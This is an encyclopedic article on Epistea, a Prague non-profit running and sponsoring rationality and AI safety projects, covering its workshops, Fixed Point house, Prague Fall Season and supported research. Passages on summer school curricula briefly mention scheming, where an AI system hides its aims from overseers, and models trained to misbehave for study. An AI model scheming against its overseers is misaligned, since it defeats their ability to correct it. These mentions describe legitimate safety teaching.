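# Epistea: the Prague organization that runs and supports AI safety and rationality projects

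## How Epistea began, who leads it and its ties to Prague researchers

Epistea is a non-profit association in Prague that runs and supports projects in AI safety, rationality and effective altruism. Its legal name is Epistea, z.s., short for *zapsaný spolek*, a registered association under Czech law. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2019 with a small group of collaborators to study and teach clear thinking, but the pandemic stopped that work within a year. In 2022 Irena Kotíková, an event organizer, and Kulveit rebuilt Epistea as a service organization. By May 2023 it ran a coworking house and a season of events in Prague, and it supported other people's projects, including a research group and a summer school on AI alignment.

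Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It overlaps with the rationality community, which grew up around the online forum LessWrong and whose members study errors in human thinking and practise correcting them. Many of them learned techniques for this from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which four people founded in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Both the EA and rationality communities use "epistemics" to mean how people and groups form, test and revise their beliefs, and the practice of doing so better. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want from them. Epistea places alignment under "existential security", its term for work that lowers the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse.

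### The 2019 workshop and the plans for 2020

Epistea's first phase produced one workshop, the Epistea Summer Experiment. Epistea advertised it for 28 July to 3 August 2019 in Loutí, in the countryside near Prague, at a price of 600 euros. The subject was group rationality, or how people can hold accurate beliefs and act on them together as well as individually.

The organizers explained the choice in a later review, *Epistea Summer Experiment (ESE)*. Rationality teaching had dealt mostly with individuals, but groups pose an additional problem because people use beliefs to coordinate as well as to track what is true. A team that professes confidence in its plan may cooperate better than one whose members each voice their doubts. Someone who resolves to "stop bullshitting" may therefore give up some of the social tools that make cooperation work. The organizers did not know how serious this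 loss is or what could be done about it, and they thought the question mattered especially for work on existential risk, which no one can do alone.

The organizers took their method from experiential education, a Czech tradition of roughly 40 years in which people learn by experiencing something instead of hearing about it. They reasoned that this approach works well for teaching about trust and team dynamics but badly for advanced mathematics. Participants played a role-playing game about the depletion of a shared resource, and another in which teams solved problems while one or two members secretly sabotaged them. They also practised noticing their half-conscious estimates of how much they trusted someone. There were also outdoor games, a campfire ritual and a few ordinary classes. One class taught the Internal Communication Framework, the team's own technique for reducing conflict within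 a person, which is based on models of the mind as a collection of agents.

The organizers recruited people who already had experience of applied rationality, such as CFAR alumni and members of Kocherga, a hub in Moscow. They feared that untested material might permanently put newcomers off good ideas, harm the community's reputation or destabilize people prone to mental health problems.

The organizers judged the week a success. In a survey at the end, half the participants rated two of the coordination games "extremely useful to improve external coordination". All of them said there were now more people they would feel comfortable asking for help with a rationality problem, about eight more on average by the organizers' rough estimate. The survey is decent evidence that people made contacts but weak evidence that anyone coordinated better afterwards, because the participants had sought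 out this kind of training before and were rating the games, not showing what they had learned. The organizers acknowledged that the sample was small and planned a later survey to see what people had retained. One participant, looking back after the pandemic had begun, also put the personal ties first, citing a close friend and collaborator gained through the workshop and a stronger bond with a future co-founder.

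According to the review, the team created "a logistical nightmare" by scheduling the workshop back-to-back with the Human-Aligned AI Summer School so that people could attend both. The team also overestimated participants' stamina and prepared some activities at the last minute. Some of the games were later reused at the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a camp for gifted teenagers that Kulveit also directed.

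For 2020 the team planned three workshops in Europe. A member posting as nora announced the first on 28 February 2020, in *Epistea Workshop Series*. It was to run for three and a half days near Oxford from 14 May, cost £400, and help participants improve their habits of forming beliefs. Two people who had attended an earlier workshop replied. One called the team "brilliant" but found the notice too terse. The other, commenting on the copy that Epistea posted on LessWrong, had "greatly enjoyed" the Summer Experiment but was "quite skeptical" that any rationality workshop has much value for work inspired by effective altruism. The 2019 survey had not measured whether the event led to better work of that kind.

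The pandemic then paused the workshops, and most of the original staff moved on to other projects.

### The rebuilding of 2022

Two years later Kotíková needed a fiscal sponsor, a registered organization that could receive and administer money for her upcoming projects. Epistea already existed and had little other work. She and Kulveit decided to turn it into an umbrella organization for projects in epistemics and existential security, with Kotíková as its leader. Epistea's May 2023 post, *Announcing a new organization*, describes this history.

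Epistea now offered mostly practical help. Its fiscal sponsorship covered payments, accounting and overall finances. It also offered to book travel and accommodation, handle reimbursements, applications and visas, organize conferences, retreats and workshops, and take on odd jobs in operations. The team worked mainly in person in Prague but supported projects worldwide, and it presented its base in the European Union as an advantage for projects located there. Epistea's own projects at that point were the Fixed Point house, the Prague Fall Season and a residency program.

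The stated purpose was to help with "clear thinking and scale-sensitive caring", where the second phrase roughly means caring more when more is at stake. The team believed that good epistemics often leads to good action in sensitive areas such as existential risk, and wanted above all to support efforts in that direction. It did not argue for this belief, which is close to the step that the sceptical attendee had doubted in 2020. Still, the services hardly depend on it, since a research group needs someone to handle its visas and invoices whether or not workshops improve anybody's judgment. In this respect, the rebuilt Epistea was less risky than the original.

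In May 2023 Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors. Jana Meixnerová was head of programs, with a focus on the Prague Fall Season. Viktorie Havlíčková was head of operations, and Linh Dan Leová was an operations associate. Martin Hrádela managed facilities, chiefly Fixed Point. Jan Šrajhans was the user experience specialist, Karin Neumanová was the interior designer, and Jiří Nádvorník and František Drahota worked on special projects. Kulveit, who had founded the organization and helped rebuild it, did not hold any of the announced staff posts.

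That announcement is also the latest dated confirmation that Kotíková leads Epistea. Its 2026 director and board members are unconfirmed. In 2025, Epistea was the fiscal sponsor for EXP, a summer workshop that Kulveit and four others described in *Announcing EXP*. They planned it for 20 to 27 June in the Jeseníky mountains and expected about 25 participants.

Like the 2019 workshop, EXP was a week of games, simulations and talks on how groups can think clearly together, but the organizers added a question about how AI systems could empower people. Epistea designed and ran the 2019 workshop, whereas EXP was an independent project whose organizers took part in a personal capacity.

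### Kotíková and Kulveit

Kotíková came to Epistea from community building and events. Her undated EA Forum profile, under the username IrenaK, describes her as a former chairperson of the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA), an experienced career coach, the head of the Prague Fall Season and co-leader of a series of CFAR workshops in Prague. In one comment she wrote that she had more than ten years of experience running events.

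The largest event she discussed there is EAGxPrague, a regional effective altruism conference. She recalled about 450 registrations and 410 attendees, close to the 10% no-show rate the organizers had planned for. The conference cost roughly £270 a person, including £120 for food. Much of the organizing team went on to create the Prague Fall Season.

A forum user named Gregory warned people about the CFAR workshops, saying CFAR had shown "gross negligence and utter corporate incompetence" in the past. Kotíková replied that he was entitled to post the warning, but that the CFAR she knew was quite different. She said she was not the person to prove this, since she was running a project with some of CFAR's people and did not speak for CFAR. She added that she and her co-leader knew about the earlier mistakes and would reduce the risks to participants as far as they reasonably could, and that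 participants would then decide whether to trust them for four and a half days. Her reply is a reasonable statement of intent, but it leaves largely unanswered Gregory's complaint that there was little evidence of change.

Kulveit, primarily a researcher, leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) at Charles University in Prague. He was previously a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects and closed in 2024. ESPR's staff page also lists him as executive director and instructor, and an undated group page of the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) lists him as its organizer.

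### Which organization is which

The Prague organizations are separate, though they are easily confused because two people hold so many roles across them. The distinction matters most for money and property. When a forum user questioned the purchase of a venue with money that had gone to ESPR, Kotíková replied that the venue's owner was neither ESPR nor CZEA but another organization, of which she was CEO. She did not name it in that reply.

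CZEA is the national association for effective altruism and also the local group for Prague. It hosts lectures and meetups and has run its own projects in AI safety and applied rationality, which is another reason outsiders confuse it with Epistea.

ESPR began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, a European version of an American camp called SPARC. In its early years it was a program of CFAR, and the American funder Open Philanthropy paid for it through a two-year, $340,000 grant to CFAR, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality*. In 2019, the year he founded Epistea, Kulveit became ESPR's director and its operations moved to a new Czech entity. The team later ran several camps a year and in 2023 brought them together under the name FABRIC, according to ESPR's *FAQ*. Since then, ESPR has been the name of just one camp, run by the Prague non-profit FABRIC. The team introduced itself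 as "formerly known as ESPR" in *ASPR and WARP*, FABRIC's announcement of two further camps.

So grants to FABRIC are separate from grants to Epistea. For example, Open Philanthropy's *FABRIC General Support* describes a grant of $1,436,000 over two years to FABRIC, which holds camps for talented young people, and does not describe any of the money as going to Epistea.

ACS is a research group at a university, not a department of Epistea. Epistea supports it, and Kulveit, who founded Epistea, leads it.

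The overlap extends beyond the leaders. Three of the four people who organized EXP with Kulveit in 2025, Mihály Bárász, Anička Doležalová and Anna Gajdová, are also listed as ESPR instructors, as is Tomáš Gavenčiak, a researcher at Charles University. Some overlap is to be expected because the community is small. In 2022, *Announcing the Prague Fall Season* counted about 20 people in Prague working full-time in or with what the season's organizers considered high-impact organizations, and about a hundred in the wider effective altruism and rationality communities. The organizers thought this was comparable to or larger than in any other city in continental Europe. A reader replied that a quick headcount in Berlin had found more than 30 full-time people.

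Epistea was also the name of a coworking space in the Dharmasala teahouse in Karlín, a district of Prague. *SSC Meetups Everywhere*, a notice for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, listed a meetup at the "rationalist coworking space Epistea" on Wednesday 25 September, almost certainly in 2019. The contact address belonged to Jiří Nádvorník, who was on the association's staff four years later.

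The Season's organizers said the teahouse space had been the heart of the Czech community since 2016, three years before Kulveit founded the association. Another commenter dated Prague's coworking space to about 2017, also before the association existed. By 2022 the space was too small for the number of people the organizers hoped to bring to Prague.

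## The Fixed Point house, the Prague Fall Season and the residencies

The Prague Fall Season was Epistea's programme for bringing residents, visitors and events together in Prague for an autumn. Epistea first ran it in 2022 and announced a second season for 2023. Most of it took place in Fixed Point, the house that replaced the crowded teahouse.

### The idea of a season

When effective altruists meet for large conferences in London or San Francisco, many arrange extra events and collaborations around them. But the period is short, nobody tells them clearly that staying longer would be worthwhile, and those who do stay find little infrastructure. The organizers explained on their website, Prague Fall Season (2022), that they wanted to change this by announcing a period of about three months, providing an office and filling the calendar with events. People would then have a reason to come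 at the same time. The organizers called this a Schelling point, a choice that people converge on because each expects the others to make it. Visitors could have the benefits of a hub for some weeks and then go home.

The organizers hoped other cities would hold seasons at other times of year, for instance a couple of winter months in the San Francisco Bay Area. People who travelled a lot might then fly less and lose less time to jet lag.

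The plan for the Prague Fall Season grew out of EAGxPrague, the effective altruism conference of 13 to 15 May 2022. Its organizers thought it a shame that everyone was in town only for a weekend, so they decided to organize a 12-week season. They credited the idea of seasons to Elizabeth Garrett, who had proposed them for people's own lives as well as for the community. Kotíková explained the personal version in a talk at EAGxBerlin in 2023. According to a third party's lecture notes, *A New Model for Global Community Building*, someone might concentrate on a career for a while, then on health, then on friends, because nobody can optimize everything at once.

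In the same talk she contrasted the season with the usual effective altruism group, which meets all year in one city or at one university, grows slowly and builds up a shared culture. A season gives up some of that stability to concentrate activity into a shorter period.

Kotíková's team also wanted an alternative to Oxford and the Bay Area that people from mainland Europe could reach more easily. EU citizens can work freely in the Czech Republic, and the organizers wrote that citizens of many other countries could come for three months without a visa. They acknowledged that Prague would not suit everyone and suggested that people who felt too steady and unambitious would do better in the Bay Area.

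### Fixed Point

Fixed Point opened in 2022 at Koperníkova 6 in Vinohrady, a historic district of Prague, beside Grébovka park. Epistea (2023) described five floors with up to 50 desks, meeting rooms, call booths, two large kitchens and a common room for up to 60 people. The house also had a small gym, a nap room and a garden. Its name refers to fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a function f has a point x where f(x) = x. According to Epistea, anyone who seriously studied the fields people in the house worked on would eventually come across such theorems.

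The guesthouse next door had four bedrooms and ten beds. An undated manual from Fixed Point lists prices from 30 euros a night for a dormitory bed to 56 euros for two people in the room with a king-size bed, and a maximum stay of three weeks. Epistea wanted teams to rent offices for long periods and outside organizers to bring hackathons, workshops, conferences and incubators lasting up to several months. It could also arrange catering, accommodation and staff for events it hosted.

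The house was subsidized at first, but in May 2023 Epistea was moving to paid membership. A dedicated desk cost 880 euros a month, including 24-hour access, lunches, snacks and use of the meeting rooms. Epistea based the price on the monthly cost of running the house and offered discounts to students and people with unstable incomes. Filling all 50 desks at full price would have brought in 44,000 euros a month, but the discounts made that unlikely, and Epistea was still looking for a long-term funder.

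One researcher who came for the 2022 season and had since worked from many places called Fixed Point the best office space they had been to, partly because of the park five minutes away. The comment is sincere enough, but it may not be representative, since the researcher chose to come and to write about it.

Epistea announced that the house would be open throughout 2023. That autumn it was the venue for a public meetup for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, according to the notice *Prague, Czech Republic ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2023* (2023). Whether Fixed Point has operated since the end of 2023 is unconfirmed.

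### The 2022 season

The first season ran from September to December 2022. Its core was a residency of up to three months. Epistea offered residents a stipend, a desk, a retreat outside Prague and reimbursement of travel and accommodation. Applicants did not need a definite project. They could be working remotely and want a change of scene, or be facing a big decision. Residents worked on subjects including animal welfare, AI safety, forecasting and pandemic preparedness, and some were still exploring what to do.

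Epistea's figures for the season do not quite agree. In May 2023, Epistea (2023) reported 25 long-term residents and more than 300 international visitors, and it wrote in its notice about the house that 350 people had visited Fixed Point. The notes on Kotíková's talk, from later that year, list 27 residents and only about 150 tracked visitors, along with about 357 people on the season's Slack workspace and more than 70 events.

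The difference of two residents is minor. The visitor figures probably differ because Epistea counted different groups. According to the notes, four CFAR workshops had 137 participants and 19 staff and instructors. Adding these to the 150 tracked visitors gives 306, which would fit "over 300". This is a guess, since some people may belong to more than one group. If it is right, about half of the visitors came for a workshop in a village about 90 minutes from Prague, and some of them may have spent little time in the house.

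The organizers had hoped for an average of 30 to 60 additional people in the city on longer stays. The 27 residents stayed an average of 9.2 weeks each, which comes to about 21 people at a time over 12 weeks. The residents alone fell short of the target, although long-term visitors may have made up the difference. The house was well used, with 55 to 60 people in it at the busiest times.

Kotíková described several problems in her talk. The team decided on the season in May and opened it in September. She said they consciously chose to start imperfectly and learn rather than wait a year and a half. They also launched the season, the rebuilt Epistea and the house at the same time, so one of the three was always short of attention. Providing rooms was not enough to keep the place intellectually stimulating for a changing mix of people.

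She advised other organizers to set up invoicing and reimbursements before anyone arrives, and to tell participants early what to expect, since residents had wanted more guidance. She also recommended writing down norms for everything from cleaning to personal conduct, because people who have just met have no shared culture to rely on. According to *A New Model for Global Community Building*, Epistea had not been fully prepared for this and felt "lucky" to have avoided major trouble.

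### Do hubs compete for the same people?

A reader of the 2022 announcement on the EA Forum worried that projects of this kind could cancel each other out. Bringing talented people together may well make them more productive, but funders could end up paying several cities to attract people mainly from one another. The reader compared this to American states outbidding one another for companies, but doubted that the problem was serious in practice. The reader expected smaller hubs to draw mostly on people who lived nearby or had no hub, and proposed giving them priority for residencies.

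Someone who knew the Prague community well replied that the season was not meant to found a new hub, and that Prague already had a community, which had concentrated on its work and neglected to tell others about it. They also argued that several hubs would make effective altruism more robust than a single giant one. If the movement were concentrated in America and became a target in political conflicts there, for example, it would suffer from the hostility and from its own members' reactions to it.

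This is a good argument for having more than one hub, but it does not show that Prague's visitors would otherwise have been far from one. The season's format is a better answer, because a person who spends nine weeks in Prague and then returns has not left another hub for good, and may bring back ideas and contacts. Another commenter, who led a small group far from any hub, had applied because they wanted some time in such an environment without moving to Prague.

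Knowing where the residents came from, and where they would otherwise have spent the autumn, would help settle the matter, but Epistea's published figures cover neither. The worry lost some of its force in 2023, when Epistea asked participants to help pay for the house and had no money for short-term visitors, so it was not outbidding other cities to attract people.

### The CFAR workshops and the argument about safety

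The four workshops were the 2022 season's largest attraction and its most disputed part. They were CFAR's first standard workshops after a nearly three-year break during the pandemic. CFAR scheduled the first for 29 September and the last for 16 to 21 November, and charged nothing, partly because the material was new and experimental. Each workshop lasted four and a half days. Participants learned techniques such as Double Crux, in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. The new workshops started from what participants wanted and how they might move towards it, whereas earlier ones had started from people's problems, which CFAR called "bugs".

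Kotíková and John Steidley organized the workshops. Gregory's warning about the workshops concerned CFAR's conduct at the teenagers' camp ESPR some years before. CFAR had allowed a man to assist there although many of its staff sometimes found him manipulative. He invited a student, a minor, to leave early and go with him to Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. Other staff stepped in, and by then the student had decided not to go. CFAR did not believe that any student was harmed, but it later said that letting him assist was an obvious error and that it should have banned him from all its events.

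Gregory argued that some failures should disqualify an organization even if it admits them candidly. He said a teacher who prepares bad lessons can improve, but a school should not keep one who lets an assistant try to take a pupil away from a field trip. Another commenter thought CFAR had "messed up very badly" but could still do good, and cited data suggesting that many leading effective altruists had benefited from its workshops. Gregory found the data unconvincing and also irrelevant, because he was objecting to the danger, not to the chance that people would lose some money and a few days on useless workshops.

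He was right to separate the two questions, because evidence that people learned something doesn't show that they were safe. The strongest reply on safety came from a commenter writing as a member of CFAR, who said that CFAR had stopped running programmes for minors, the setting in which the worst failure occurred. But the commenter added that adults should not expect CFAR to vet its environment especially carefully or reliably, and that many adults would not base their decision on this anyway.

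Kotíková's reply had left the decision to the participants, but to decide well they needed to know what the organizers had changed. Another commenter therefore asked which safeguards were in place, such as a code of conduct or a named person to take concerns to, and received no answer in the discussion. Kotíková later remarked that Epistea had been lucky to avoid major trouble. She was referring to the season in general, but her remark suggests that the question was fair. The workshops may have had safeguards that nobody listed, but a cautious person had good reason to stay away given what the organizers had made public.

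CFAR considers the series a success. In *2022 Czech Workshops*, Kingsley (2025) wrote that participants and staff had learned a lot and that the series had kept public workshops going, though he gave no survey results. Kotíková, writing as IrenaK, had hoped for more workshops the following year. But as of September 2025, the 2022 workshops were the last standard ones CFAR had taught in the Czech Republic, where it had held one or two a year from 2017 to 2020.

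### The 2023 residency

For 2023 Epistea narrowed the season to existential security, epistemics and rationality, and rebuilt the residency around teams. It planned ten weeks at Fixed Point, from 18 September to 25 November. The call for applications, Epistea's *New wind in rationality's sails* (2023), invited 20 to 30 people in teams of three to five. Each member had to give the project at least 20 hours a week and could keep a job alongside it. By the end, each team had to produce something concrete, such as a paper, course, tool or workshop, or reach a major milestone. This was a change from 2022, when a resident could come just to think something over, and it addressed the residents' complaint about unclear expectations.

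Epistea compared the programme to SERI MATS and PIBBSS, which train researchers for work on AI alignment, but this one focused on how people think. Epistea gave three reasons for this focus. Research on new methods of rationality had slowed down, and few people still worked on it. The LessWrong community had turned most of its attention to direct work on AI risk. Epistea also believed that many of the problems powerful AI might bring depend on how clearly people can think, especially in groups. A few more people working on clear thinking might therefore achieve more than the same number added to a crowded field.

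Eligible projects included rethinking applied rationality from its foundations and continuing Epistea's earlier work on group rationality, for example by looking for ways groups can coordinate without relying on false beliefs. Teams could also build an AI tool that guides two people through a Double Crux, write simple explanations of AI risk for the general public, or develop tools to keep people from becoming what Epistea called "ideological bots". The tentative mentors included Kulveit and Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR.

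The argument for this focus gives reasonable grounds for thinking the subject is important and neglected, but not for thinking that a small team can make progress on it in ten weeks. The first commenter on LessWrong raised this point, asking that participants test their results against reality, ideally by showing that they had become measurably more capable and that others who did the same training had too. A second commenter answered that demanding quick, visible results would kill off many valuable things. A third argued that useful methods tend to raise the rate at which people improve, perhaps from 15% a year to 80%, and that two months is too short to see this.

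The third commenter is partly right. After two months, those rates would produce gains of about 2% and 10%, a difference that is easy to miss in something as hard to measure as clear thinking. After three years, though, one person would be about 1.5 times as capable as at the start and the other almost six times, so a later follow-up should easily find the effect if the methods worked that well. Another commenter asked what other signs would show that the training was useful, and got no clear answer.

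Funding was uncertain until late. CFAR had tentatively committed to paying for part of the programme, and Epistea could promise offices, lunches and mentoring but could only "possibly" cover travel, housing or salaries. Shortly before the start, Prague Fall Season (2023) expected 30 residents, the top of the planned range, and invited short-term visitors to come at their own expense. Two readers asked for a calendar of events, which one of them had not found on the season's website.

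Three years after the 2023 residency, Epistea does not appear to have published an account of what the teams produced, or figures for the season like those for 2022. Such a follow-up could have tested the case for the residency. Some teams may have published work without mentioning the residency. There is no sign of a Prague Fall Season or an Epistea Residency after 2023.

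## The AI safety events and research groups that Epistea supports

Fixed Point, the Prague Fall Season and the residency were Epistea's own projects, but in AI safety Epistea mostly helps projects that other people lead. A project can use only some of Epistea's services. For example, one may rely on Epistea to organize an event, while another may only have it receive grants, in which case Epistea's staff may do little besides the accounts.

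In May 2023 Epistea named three projects it supported, but did not specify what each received. They were the research group ACS, the Human-Aligned AI Summer School (HAAISS) and PIBBSS, a programme that brings scientists from other fields into AI safety. ACS and the summer school are both in Prague and need the kind of office and event work that Epistea's staff do, so they probably got practical help as well as fiscal sponsorship. It is harder to guess what PIBBSS got. Epistea's only confirmed role in the ILIAD Odyssey (a conference in California) and five other projects is receiving grants for them.

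### The Human-Aligned AI Summer School

HAAISS teaches AI alignment in Prague over four days in summer. It began in 2018, a year before Kulveit founded Epistea, and the second school caused the scheduling difficulties of the 2019 Summer Experiment. After a break during the pandemic, the third ran from 4 to 7 August 2022, according to *prg.ai newsletter #25* (2022), a bulletin about AI in Prague. The fourth ran from 17 to 20 July 2024 and the fifth from 22 to 25 July 2025. The organizers announced the sixth for 13 to 16 July 2026.

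The organizers planned for 150 participants in 2022, 130 in 2024 and 120 in 2025. CZEA received the school's grant in 2022, but by 2024 the grant went to Epistea. Epistea already had its own events staff by then, so it was well suited to host the school.

The organizers invite PhD students, machine learning researchers working outside academia, talented students and others who want to learn about alignment. They expect participants to understand current machine learning and some of the theory behind it. In *Announcing Human-aligned AI Summer School* (2024), they explained that they teach approaches and frameworks more than the latest results. That seems right for a four-day course, since results in this field date quickly and someone who understands the main approaches can read new results on their own. The program includes lectures, small workshops and discussions, expert panels, and time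 for participants to talk through project ideas.

A participant in the first school summarized about 15 hours of talks in *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*. One talk dealt with side effects, the damage an AI system may do on the way to its goal because nobody told it not to. The proposed remedy was to penalize the system for cutting off possibilities that would have stayed open if it had done nothing. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, a player who pushes a box into a corner can never get it out, so an agent with this penalty has a reason to take a longer route. The method led to safe behaviour in a simple simulated world like Sokoban and in another with a conveyor belt. The participant listed as open questions how to work out what would have happened if the system had done nothing and how well the method would work for an AI with general abilities.

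By 2024 the organizers had devoted much of the course to large language models. One topic was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns from the comparisons which answers to reward. Another was direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model directly, without a second model. The organizers also planned sessions on the shortcomings of these methods, testing how models behave, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

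The 2025 summer school added strategy, including governance and the economics of AI, according to *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025). The technical part covered "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. It also covered "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study how misbehaviour arises. A third part dealt with theories of agency and cooperation.

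The 2026 programme began with the classical arguments for AI risk. In *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* (2026) the organizers promised to examine how each had fared "against a decade of evidence". The arguments included mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that pursues a different goal from the one it was trained for, and scheming, in which a system hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Examining the evidence was a good addition, because teachers who hope to recruit people to a field are tempted to present its founding arguments at their strongest, and students who know where those arguments have failed can choose better problems.

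The 2026 school was also to cover how companies now train their models after the initial stage, for instance by rewarding answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. Another topic was whether capable, separately trained AI systems develop similar internal representations of the world. If they do, and those representations resemble human concepts, people may find it easier to work out a system's goals. The organizers had not confirmed the speakers when they opened applications.

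Seven of the ten speakers for 2025 had a university affiliation, including Kulveit, Vojta Kovarik of the Czech Technical University, and Fazl Barez and Lewis Hammond of Oxford. Two worked at leading AI companies. Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind was due to come in person, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was to speak remotely. The tenth, Standa Fort, had worked at both companies and was by then at a startup.

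In late June 2025, less than four weeks before the school, the organizers still had places and some extra money for financial support. They especially wanted technical students and researchers new to alignment. This suggests that they were shorter of suitable applicants than of money that year, although they described the people they had already accepted as very strong. In 2026 they expected most places to be filled by mid-June.

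The organizers' announcements for 2024, 2025 and 2026 include no figures on what earlier participants went on to do. The organizers fill their places, which shows that people want the course, but its value depends largely on whether it helps people do useful alignment research. The organizers could survey participants a year later about whether they had changed jobs or research topics, and ask the same questions of applicants who had narrowly missed a place. Without that comparison, they could credit the school for people who were entering the field anyway.

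### ACS and gradual disempowerment

ACS studies what alignment means when many people and many AI systems interact. The group belongs to the Center for Theoretical Study, an institute at Charles University. Kulveit's research covers hierarchical agency and active inference, according to PAIR, a camp he directed in 2023 and 2024.

Hierarchical agency concerns agents that consist of smaller agents. For example, a company can pursue profit although its employees have other aims, and a person can be torn between motives. The Summer Experiment's technique for reducing inner conflict drew on the same idea. Game theory describes how separate agents compete or cooperate, but it is less useful for explaining how the goals of a whole depend on the goals of its parts. This relationship matters for alignment because AI systems could serve each employee faithfully while the company drifted towards something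 none of them wanted.

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as ways for an agent to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise the expectation or put on a coat.

*Position*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, applies the group's way of thinking to whole societies. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a major machine learning conference and lists ACS as its first affiliation.

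They start from the fact that these systems need people. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This need gives people influence even where they have no formal say. If AI systems can do the same things better and more cheaply, much of that influence disappears. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less to lose when its citizens are unhappy or out of work.

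People could try to use one kind of power to protect another, for example by voting for laws that preserve human jobs. But companies that gain from replacing workers would have reason to lobby against those laws and influence public opinion. If they succeeded, they would grow richer and could spend more on the next campaign. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that losses of human power in each area could reinforce losses in the others until they were effectively irreversible, which would be an existential catastrophe. They call for technical research and governance to address this gradual loss as well as sudden disasters.

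Every AI system in this scenario could do what its owner wants, so making individual systems obedient would not be enough. This is the strongest part of the argument and the reason a group concerned with complex systems took up the problem.

The argument is weaker when it moves from a plausible mechanism to a likely outcome, because the links between the economy, the state and culture can also work in people's favour. Voters have power now, and they could use it to spread the ownership of AI companies or to tax those companies' profits and pay everyone an income. Oil states are a rough comparison. Many rulers who live on oil revenue answer very little to their citizens, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. Much therefore depends on whether people act while governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons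 to think that delay would be dangerous, but they do not show how likely people are to wait too long.

The summer school's organizers also put gradual disempowerment on the 2025 programme. A year later, they planned to ask how to align a whole civilization after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) arrives.

### PIBBSS

The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship brings researchers who study natural and social systems into AI safety. Cells, brains, markets and states show behaviour that looks purposeful, and scientists have studied them for much longer than they have studied advanced AI.

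A biologist, for example, knows how the body stops single cells from multiplying in ways that harm it, and how cancer escapes these controls. This knowledge might suggest ways for a system of many AI agents to restrain one that pursues its own goals. The analogy can only be a starting point, since an AI system can copy itself exactly and in seconds, which no animal can do. But people trained only in alignment might not think of it, which is a good reason to include people from other fields.

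By 2025 PIBBSS had its own legal entity. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), a list of recommended grants from the investor Jaan Tallinn, lists Principles of Intelligence (a shortened form of PIBBSS's old name) as the charity receiving money for PIBBSS. Epistea was still the recipient for ACS. Epistea may continue to help PIBBSS in other ways, but its 2023 description of PIBBSS as a supported project is no longer reliable.

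### The ILIAD Odyssey

ILIAD is an alignment conference with a mathematical focus, first held in the summer of 2024. The organizers planned the second, called Odyssey, for 25 to 29 August 2025 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California. According to *Announcing ILIAD2*, they expected more than 100 people, offered free tickets, and helped with travel and accommodation for those who needed it. Participants proposed and led the sessions. The physicist James Crutchfield, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant were among those who confirmed early.

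Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Epistea to support Odyssey, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference*. Epistea has no other known role in the conference. A grant to a fiscal sponsor doesn't show that its staff organized the event, and Berkeley is far from Epistea's team, so Odyssey is best counted among the projects for which Epistea only received money. The conference's website, in a March 2026 copy on Longterm Wiki, confirms that it took place. The organizers later announced a third ILIAD for 3 to 7 August 2026, again at Lighthaven, in *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID*.

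The series also publishes a journal. Gietelink Oldenziel (2025) reported in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that the first issue contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference, and invited papers for a second issue connected with Odyssey. The journal is meant to bridge the gap between academia and the Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers publish informally. Its editors care less about whether a paper is novel enough to "deserve" publication than about whether at least a few researchers would find it much more useful than existing work.

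Nine papers are a respectable result for a new conference, and the editors' test suits a young field, where a clear explanation can be more valuable than a small new theorem. But the papers came from the first conference, not the one Epistea's grants supported, and some of their authors would probably have written them anyway.

### Sentinel, Simplex, Live Theory and others

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) also lists Epistea as the receiving charity for three projects besides ACS that year. Sentinel is a team of forecasters that looks for early signs of global catastrophes. Simplex uses physicists' mathematics of complex processes to study how neural networks represent the world internally. Its co-founder Adam Shai was another of the early names on Odyssey's list. The AI Futures Project forecasts how advanced AI may develop and is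 best known for AI 2027, a scenario it published in 2025.

In the 2025 round, Epistea received funding for two new projects, Live Theory and Amplifying AI Safety. Live Theory appears to be the research programme of that name started by the alignment researcher Sahil, who asks how AI could help people adapt theories to each situation instead of applying one fixed theory everywhere. Amplifying AI Safety is harder to identify, and its work is unconfirmed.

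The AI Futures Project, like PIBBSS, had its own charity by then. The fund named Epistea as the recipient for other projects that year, but not for Sentinel or Simplex.

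## Fiscal sponsorship, funders and the dispute over FTX money

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended a grant for ACS, with Epistea to receive the money. This kind of fiscal sponsorship can make Epistea look much richer than it is.

### How fiscal sponsorship works

Suppose three researchers have a plan and an interested funder but no registered organization. They have no bank account to receive a grant, and nobody can sign an employment contract on the project's behalf. Founding a charity may take months, and the project may last only a year, so they ask an existing organization such as Epistea to be their fiscal sponsor and name it in their application.

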